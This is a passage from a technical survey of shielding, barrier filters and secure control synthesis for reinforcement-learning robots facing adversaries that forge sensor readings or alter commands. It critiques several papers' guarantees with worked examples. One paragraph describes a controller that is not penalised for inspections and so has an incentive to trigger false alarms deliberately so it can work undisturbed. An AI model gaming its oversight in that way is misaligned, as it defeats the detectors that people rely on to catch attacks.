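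In a second grid world, with slippery tiles beside lava, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.01 or 0.001. Pranger and Könighofer say that their shields enforce the chosen threshold. When the threshold is above 0, this is true only of each action by itself, and the total risk over many steps can be much higher. The threshold of 0 in the pursuit game avoids this problem. Their software also lists every state, which limits it to small models.

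### A backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once: a task policy that learns to earn rewards and a backup policy that learns to make a violation as unlikely as possible. At each step $t$, the agent takes the task policy's action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below an allowance $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The allowances add up to at most the overall limit $\varepsilon$.

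The method handles all regular safety properties, which are those whose violations a finite automaton can detect. These properties include every LTL safety formula. One example in the paper requires the submarine in Seaquest to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Expressing this rule takes an automaton with 31 states.

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy's risk at the start is below $\varepsilon$. This doesn't follow, because the starting risk and the later allowances can add up to more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the run has ten steps with an allowance of 0.01 each, and the robot starts on a ledge where it falls with probability 0.09 whatever it does. If it survives, the task policy can take nine more actions with a risk of 0.0099 each, all of which pass the test. The total risk is then about 0.17.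 The claim holds if the starting risk plus all the allowances is at most $\varepsilon$.

How much the designer knows determines when the guarantee applies during learning. If the transition probabilities are known, it applies from the first step. If the agent estimates them, it applies only after enough visits to every state-action pair. For 400 states, five actions, a ten-step horizon and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about five billion visits to each pair at 99 per cent confidence, ignoring a constant factor. If the agent learns the risks directly without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit. None of these results protects an agent that starts with no knowledge.

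In the experiments on small models, both learning versions almost always met their safety limits. Most of the exceptions were in the larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli also compare the version with known probabilities to ProbShield, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended to robust MDPs.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
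|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method falls slightly short of the required safety once, which could be sampling error. RECREG gets more reward on all four tasks, although ProbShield preserves the best safe policy in theory. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the gap in reward to ProbShield requiring the agent to divide its risk budget among all possible next states as well as choose an action.

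RECREG does not model an adversary. To use it against one, the designer would have to train the backup policy against the worst attack and calculate each action's risk assuming that attack.

### Filtering continuous commands

For a machine with continuous commands, a barrier function $h$ can replace a shield without requiring a grid. When the learner proposes a command $u_L$, a filter outputs the permitted command $u$ that minimises $\lVert u-u_L\rVert^2$ while meeting the robust barrier condition for every disturbance.

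On the landing, the robot's next position is $0.5x+u$ plus a disturbance of up to 0.2 metres, and the stairs begin one metre from the middle. As before, the safe set extends 0.9 metres in each direction, and here the condition only requires the robot to stay in the set. The filter must then keep $0.5x+u$ between $-0.7$ and $0.7$. If the robot is at 0.6 and the learner proposes $u=0.6$, the filter reduces the command to 0.4, so that even the worst disturbance takes the robot no further than 0.9.

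A filter designed without accounting for the disturbance would pass the original command unchanged, and the same push would take the robot to 1.1 metres, on the stairs. A filter designed for disturbances of up to 0.1 metres would set $u=0.5$, and the robot would reach the edge of the stairs at one metre.

Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, combine such a filter with a temporal-logic task. The formula specifies the robot's goals, and control Lyapunov functions, which decrease as the robot approaches a goal, guide its exploration. The barrier functions keep the robot safe during both training and use.

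Solving a safety game finds every safe state of a finite model, while a barrier function may cover only part of the safe region. However, the barrier filter needs only one small optimisation per step and handles continuous commands without rounding them to a grid. It requires equations for the robot's motion and a function $h$ that has been verified with the motors' limits taken into account. Without that verification, the robot may reach a state where no permitted command meets the barrier condition.

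### Side effects on learning

A shield that replaces actions can mislead the learner about what its choices do. On the landing, every proposal above 0.4 has the same effect, so the learner cannot learn which of them is better. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the agent for a blocked action, or giving that action the reward its replacement earned. Under either rule, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

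What a shielded agent learns can depend on how many actions it proposes at each step and whether it is penalized for the ones the shield blocks. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only shielded agent to find the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for blocked ones. Shielded agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths.

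Goodall and Belardinelli give every blocked action a value of 0. Their convergence proof requires rewards that are never negative, so that 0 is the lowest possible value. If the agent instead loses a point at every step, 0 is higher than the value of any allowed action, and the agent will keep proposing actions that the shield blocks. The returns in their media-streaming test are negative, so the proof doesn't cover that test unless the program shifts the rewards.

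Giving the agent a list of safe actions avoids most of these problems. Removing the unsafe actions from the game leaves an ordinary learning problem, and Alshiekh and colleagues show that the usual convergence results still hold if the learner can also see the shield's memory. In several of their tests, the shielded agents learned faster because they wasted no time on failures.

### Shields and the depot

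A shield for the stairwell clause does not make the robot visit the depot. Even without an adversary, a robot that stands still at cell 1 of the corridor satisfies the shield.

The shield can also make the depot unreachable. If the only route carries a 0.01 risk per trip and the limit for the whole run is 0.05, a shield that enforces the limit will permanently block the route after about five trips. A better shield wouldn't help, because no controller could visit the depot forever by that route and stay within the limit.

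In other cases, a better shield would help. Suppose a one-way door leads to a storeroom that is safe but has no exit. A shield that enforces only the stairwell clause lets the robot enter, and the robot can then never return to the depot. The designer can prevent this by computing the winning region for the whole task, as Georgescu and colleagues do for GR(1) specifications with their liveness-preserving shields.

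### When the safety model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a safety model the main downside of their method and argue that it is unavoidable. An agent with no knowledge of which actions are dangerous can find out only by trying them. The model can be much simpler than the machine, as long as it includes everything the machine might do. For the water tank, the designer needs to know the limits on the inflow and outflow, but the agent can learn the heater's energy use.

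A model that leaves out a possible attack is more dangerous than one that is too cautious. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues only has to work in environments that match the model. In their safety game, the controller therefore wins automatically if the environment does something the model excludes, and the shield then allows every action. If the model of the corridor says that pushes at cell 2 move the robot by at most one cell, a single two-cell push there by an attacker turns the shield off. A designer who expects an attacker should replace this rule with an emergency response, such as driving away from the stairwell until someone corrects the model.

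## What if the controller's readings are incomplete or falsified?

Driving away from the stairwell is a good emergency response only if the robot can accurately locate itself. Nearly every controller described so far also depends on accurate state information, because it uses the current state to look up its command.

Suppose the robot works in the corridor with the depot at cell 0, a wall behind the depot, and the stairwell at cell 5. It drives to the depot and, after each visit, moves to cell 1 with the command $+1$. This command is safe at the depot, but an adversary can exploit it without tampering with the motors. If the adversary makes the sensor report cell 0 when the robot is at cell 4, the robot gives the same command and drives into the stairwell.

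Forged readings can also hide a failure to make progress. The controller updates its copy of the automaton from the reported position. If the adversary reports that the robot is at the depot at every other step, that copy enters *just visited* infinitely often, even if the robot never reaches the depot.

### Hidden, noisy and forged positions

A reading can be true but incomplete. A sensor that reports only "depot" or "corridor" is always correct, but its readings don't distinguish cell 1 from cell 4.

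If each noisy position reading is correct with probability 0.8 and the errors are independent, a robot that stands still and takes five readings gets a correct majority with probability 0.94. Taking more readings doesn't help against a forger, who can repeat the same false position every time.

An adversary that can forge every reading can show the robot the same position forever, so the robot can guarantee no more than it could without sensors. In this corridor, the policy that relies on its readings fails, but a robot that always commands $-1$ still reaches the depot and stays against the wall.

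In a partially observable stochastic game, each side receives an observation instead of the state. When the state is $s$, the controller sees $o$ with probability $O(o\mid s)$, and the adversary has its own observation function. These functions are fixed, so they can model hidden or noisy positions but not forged ones. To model forgery, the designer can add a displayed position to the state, let the adversary's action set it, and let the controller observe only that displayed position.

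### Controllers with limited memory

When the state is hidden, the best command can depend on everything the controller has observed and done. The controller can summarise this history as a belief, which gives the probability of each state. But a belief can take uncountably many values, so the controller cannot store a table with one entry for each.

*Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the defender and the adversary each a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory states and was also used against false time stamps. When the defender's controller is in memory state $g$ and receives observation $o$, it chooses a command $u_C$ and its next memory state $g'$ with probability $\mu(g',u_C\mid g,o)$. The adversary's controller works the same way, with memory state $h$, observation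 $w$ and policy $\tau$.

Once both controllers are fixed, the whole system is a Markov chain whose states $(s,q,g,h)$ combine the floor cell, the automaton state and the two memories. A move to $(s',q',g',h')$ has probability

$$\sum_{o,w,u_C,u_A} O_C(o\mid s)\,O_A(w\mid s)\,\mu(g',u_C\mid g,o)\,\tau(h',u_A\mid h,w)\,Pr\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),u_C,u_A\big).$$

The defender's policy does not depend on the automaton state $q$. A robot that can't observe its position can't be sure which labels its run has produced, so it also has to use its memory in place of the automaton to track progress on the specification.

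As in the fully observed game, the run settles with probability 1 in a recurrent set, a set of states that it keeps revisiting. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the probability of reaching a recurrent set that meets the Rabin condition, meaning that for some pair it contains a state of $K$ and none of $L$. The designer looks for the defender's controller that maximizes this probability against the worst adversary controller of a given size.

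To find candidates, the 2019 algorithm splits the graph of possible moves into strongly connected components, as Niu and Clark's 2019 search for accepting components does. It then forbids defender actions that could lead out of a component or into a state of $L$, and keeps a candidate if a state of $K$ is recurrent in what remains. The journal version, *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021), adds value iteration to maximise the probability of success for controllers of fixed size, and a way to enlarge the defender's controller to raise that probability further.

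Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove the 2019 algorithm sound, but only in the sense that each pair of candidates produces at least one suitable recurrent set. The test assumes that the adversary plays all its remaining moves with positive probability, so, like Niu and Clark's search, it does not account for an adversary that cancels every command.

### What a small memory costs

Suppose each round trip from the depot passes two junctions that look identical to the robot. It must turn left at the first and right at the second, and a wrong turn at either leads into the stairwell. A controller with one memory state must use the same probability $p$ of turning left at both, so it completes the trip with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. Over an infinite run, its probability of satisfying the task is 0. A controller with two memory states can remember that it has passed the first junction,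 so it completes every trip and satisfies the task with probability 1. If nine left turns came before the right turn, the robot would need ten memory states.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume that the designer knows how much memory the adversary has. This matters too, because a guarantee against an adversary with less memory may not hold against one with more. For example, a robot could alternate between the two doors from the matching game while facing an adversary that can't see it. An adversary with one memory state has to unlock each door with a fixed probability, so the robot eventually gets in with probability 1. An adversary with two memory states can alternate as well, always unlocking the door the robot isn't trying, so the robot never gets in.

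The example uses the depot-and-stairwell formula on a three-by-two grid. The goal is in a corner, and the unsafe cell is next to it in the middle of the same row. Each command works with probability 0.8, or 0.6 under attack, and otherwise the robot stays put or slips to another neighbouring cell. The defender has two memory states and the adversary has one. The algorithm finds candidates that make goal states recurrent, but with a small controller it can report no solution for some starting positions even when one exists.

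To illustrate this shortcoming, the paper states that some policy takes the robot from every other safe cell to the goal with probability 1. That is true only if the robot may pass through the unsafe cell. If all four commands follow the printed pattern, even a robot that sees its position satisfies the full formula with a worst-case probability of only about 0.70 when it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, and about 0.94 when it starts in the cell beside the goal. The example is also a poor test of sensing because its two readings, "correct" and "wrong", have the same probabilities in every cell and so give no information about the robot's position.

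More memory is expensive. In the 2019 algorithm, doubling the number of memory states on either side multiplies the worst-case computing time by four.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Limiting the memory gives up optimality, but some restriction is unavoidable. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows why by connecting these games to robust POMDPs. A robust POMDP is a robust MDP with a partly hidden state, in which the environment can choose new transition probabilities after every command. Each set of permitted distributions must be a polytope, meaning that every distribution in it is a mixture of finitely many corner distributions. The environment must also be free to choose separately for each state and action.

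The construction turns the environment into a second player. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the game moves to a new state $(s,a)$. The environment then picks a corner of the polytope, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. For example, if a shortcut ends in a fall with a probability between 0.02 and 0.10, the environment picks either 0.02 or 0.10, and it can produce any value in between by randomising. The new states keep the observations and acceptance condition of the old ones, so the game has the same value as the robust POMDP.

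The game's size grows linearly with the number of corners, which can be large. If a command has 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1, the polytope has 184,756 corners.

The reverse construction is harder because a player in a game can observe the result of the agent's move before responding, while the environment in a robust POMDP has to respond to the move immediately. Latha and colleagues insert a dummy state in which the agent has only one action. In that state, the environment observes the result of the agent's real move and then chooses its probabilities, so neither side gains or loses information.

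Since each problem can be translated into the other in polynomial time, known results about games carry over. The table covers the case where the robot has a partial view and the environment sees everything, which is the natural assumption when the attacker is well informed. "Exponential" means the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm exists but may take exponential time. "Undecidable" means no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every model.

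| Task | Can every possible run succeed? | Can the robot succeed with probability 1? | Can it get arbitrarily close to 1? | Can it reach a given probability, such as 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the stairwell | exponential | exponential | exponential | undecidable |
| Reach the depot once | exponential | exponential | undecidable | undecidable |
| Visit the depot infinitely often | exponential | exponential | undecidable | undecidable |
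| Eventually stay at the depot forever | exponential | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

With its automaton, the full depot-and-stairwell task belongs in the third row. An algorithm can therefore determine whether the robot can succeed with probability 1, but not, in general, whether it can succeed with probability 0.9. If both sides see the state, all these questions are decidable, and the first three take at most quadratic time for the four tasks. If the environment's view is also partial, no one yet knows whether an algorithm can answer the probability-1 question for the second and third rows.

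The paper is purely theoretical, and its results concern controllers with unlimited memory. Ramasubramanian and colleagues cite an earlier result that searching for finite-memory strategies is EXPTIME-complete for qualitative questions about parity tasks, which cover all omega-regular tasks.

### Outvoting a forged sensor

If the adversary can falsify the readings of only some sensors, the other sensors' readings can reveal the attack. *Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints under Sensor Faults* (Niu, Li and Clark, 2022) assumes that the designer has a finite list of the sets of sensors the adversary might attack. The adversary chooses one set at the start and can't switch later, but it can add any signal to the readings of the sensors in that set.

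For each set of suspect sensors on the list, the controller runs an extended Kalman filter, which estimates the state from a model of the motion and noisy measurements. Each filter ignores the sensors in its set, so at least one filter uses only unfalsified readings. If some command is suitable for every estimate, the controller can use it without knowing which sensors are under attack. Otherwise, it looks for two filters whose estimates differ by more than a threshold. It then computes a baseline estimate without any sensor that either filter ignores, and discards the filter whose estimate disagrees with the baseline.

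Suppose the robot is at cell 4 and has a camera, a wheel counter and a ceiling beacon, at most one of which is forged. The beacon reads cell 0 and the others read cell 4. Each filter ignores one sensor and, for simplicity, averages the other two. The filter that ignores the beacon gives 4, while the other two give 2. To compare "the beacon is forged" with "the camera is forged", the controller ignores both sensors and uses the wheel counter, which reads 4. It therefore discards the filter that ignores the camera, because that filter's estimate is 2. The same comparison with the camera as the baseline eliminates the filter that ignores the wheel counter.

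With only two sensors, none would be left for the baseline. If each sensor can measure the position on its own, the robot needs three sensors to withstand one forgery and five to withstand two. The comparison also doesn't detect a forgery smaller than the threshold, so the controller needs a safety margin large enough to absorb it.

Niu and colleagues write the task in Gaussian distribution temporal logic, whose basic statements concern the estimate and its uncertainty. A formula can require, for example, that the robot's estimated position is at least a metre from the stairs and that the variance is small. They split the task into steps of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one" and use barrier functions to choose commands. In a simulation with two wheeled robots, their method satisfies the specification but a baseline does not.

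The paper proves that the task succeeds with probability 1 if the estimation errors stay below certain thresholds. This is a serious restriction for an endless task. The paper's lemma bounds the error for all time with probability close to 1, but the model adds Gaussian noise at every moment. In a linear system, such noise will eventually push the error past any fixed threshold, with probability 1. The guarantee is more plausible for a task that ends within a limited time.

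### An attacker that has to avoid detection

An intrusion detector can limit attacks on the motors as well. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that alters commands and knows how the detector works. Both sides see the true state. The controller wins if it detects the attacker or completes the task:

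$$\varphi_{\mathrm{WIN}}=\varphi_{\mathrm{IDS}}\vee\varphi_{\mathrm{TASK}}.$$

An alarm alone can't count as detection. If the robot moves in an unintended direction with probability 0.1, and two such anomalies within four steps raise an alarm, a false alarm occurs after 47 steps on average. Over an infinite run, the controller would win with probability 1 without doing anything. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore let an alarm start a period of close inspection, during which the system recognises any attack:

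$$\varphi_{\mathrm{IDS}}=\mathsf F\big(\mathit{anomaly}\wedge\mathsf X\mathsf F^{\le m}(\mathit{anomaly}\wedge\mathsf X\mathsf F^{\le n}\,\mathit{attack})\big).$$

In words, an anomaly occurs, a second follows soon afterwards, and then an attack occurs during the inspection.

The detector can make a hopeless task achievable. In the corridor where the attacker can cancel every command, the worst-case probability of visiting the depot infinitely often was 0. Suppose a second anomaly within five steps raises the alarm, and the inspection lasts five steps. To keep attacking undetected, the attacker must repeatedly leave the robot alone for at least five consecutive steps. The robot needs only four to reach the depot from cell 4, so the worst-case probability rises to 1.

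The detector protects safety much less well. An attacker that can push the robot by two cells can send it into the stairwell with a single attack at cell 4. Under the formula above, the controller would still win if that push came during an inspection, because the attack would be detected. Bozkurt and colleagues correct this by replacing *attack* with $\mathit{attack}\wedge\mathsf X\mathsf F\,\mathit{attack}$. The attacker can then make one detected attack and still win if the robot can no longer complete its task. It loses if it attacks again, which represents its removal from the system.

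They also point out that this formula doesn't penalize the controller for inspections. The robot therefore has an incentive to drive over slippery floor and trigger false alarms, because it can work undisturbed while the system is on alert.

Since $\varphi_{\mathrm{WIN}}$ is an LTL formula, the controller can learn to satisfy it with the rewards and discounts that Bozkurt and colleagues developed for stochastic games. They apply the method to simulated surveillance and task-sequencing problems. The approach depends on sensor readings that haven't been falsified, because an attacker that can also forge positions can push the robot and then report the cell where it should have arrived, and the detector would find no anomaly.

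### Gradual forgery and cost limits

A position reading that jumps by ten metres is easy to notice. One that drifts by ten centimetres per step may not be, although after 100 steps the error is the same. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train agents against forgeries that are correlated over time in this way. If $p_t$ is the false shift in the observation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

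$$\lVert p_t-p_{t-1}\rVert\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert,$$

so the permitted change grows as the attack continues.

Their setting is constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected discounted cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit. TCRL estimates the worst cost that forged observations could cause:

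$$\underline Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}\underline Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $\Omega(s')$ contains every action the agent might take if the attacker shifted its observation of $s'$ by up to a fixed amount. The paper's formula for training the network uses a minimum instead of the maximum, presumably a misprint, since a minimum would estimate the mildest attack. TCRL also limits how strongly successive rewards correlate and how fast their distribution changes, to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

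The experiments use a simulated ball and car. Each has to circle a hazard in one task and run between two boundaries in another. The table shows the average safety cost under the correlated attack and under an older attack that chooses each observation to maximise the expected cost. The middle method, which was trained with the maximum-cost attack, is the strongest baseline in most cases.

| Task | Attack | No robust training | Trained on maximum-cost attack | TCRL |
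|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | correlated | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball, circle | maximum-cost | 76.36 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball, run | correlated | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Ball, run | maximum-cost | 10.59 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Car, circle | correlated | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car, circle | maximum-cost | 25.58 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Car, run | correlated | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Car, run | maximum-cost | 282 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

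Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces the cost by up to 190.77 times. That figure comes from the car's running task and compares TCRL with an agent trained on random noise, whose cost was 34.52. TCRL's cost is half that of the strongest baseline in that task. The improvement is much larger for the ball, but in the car's circling task it is too small to be meaningful given the variation between runs.

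The maximum-cost attack causes TCRL a higher cost than the correlated attack in all four tasks, so the correlated attack is also not the worst case for TCRL, although the paper calls it that. TCRL also does worse than the middle method against the maximum-cost attack in every task. The correlated attacker is supposed to lower the agent's reward too, yet TCRL earns more under this attack than with no attack at all. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's defensive strategy, but a stronger attacker would have kept the reward lower by leaving the observations unchanged.

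Even a perfectly enforced cost limit is weaker than the depot-and-stairwell specification. Suppose each step in the stairwell costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the limit is 5. A robot that is certain to fall in at step 300 and stay there has a discounted cost of 4.9, so it meets the limit, although its probability of satisfying $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{stairs}$ is 0. The designer can fix this by assigning an undiscounted cost of 1 to the first fall only, so that the expected cost equals the probability of ever falling. The depot clause can't be expressed as a cost on the first violation, because no finite part of a run can violate it.
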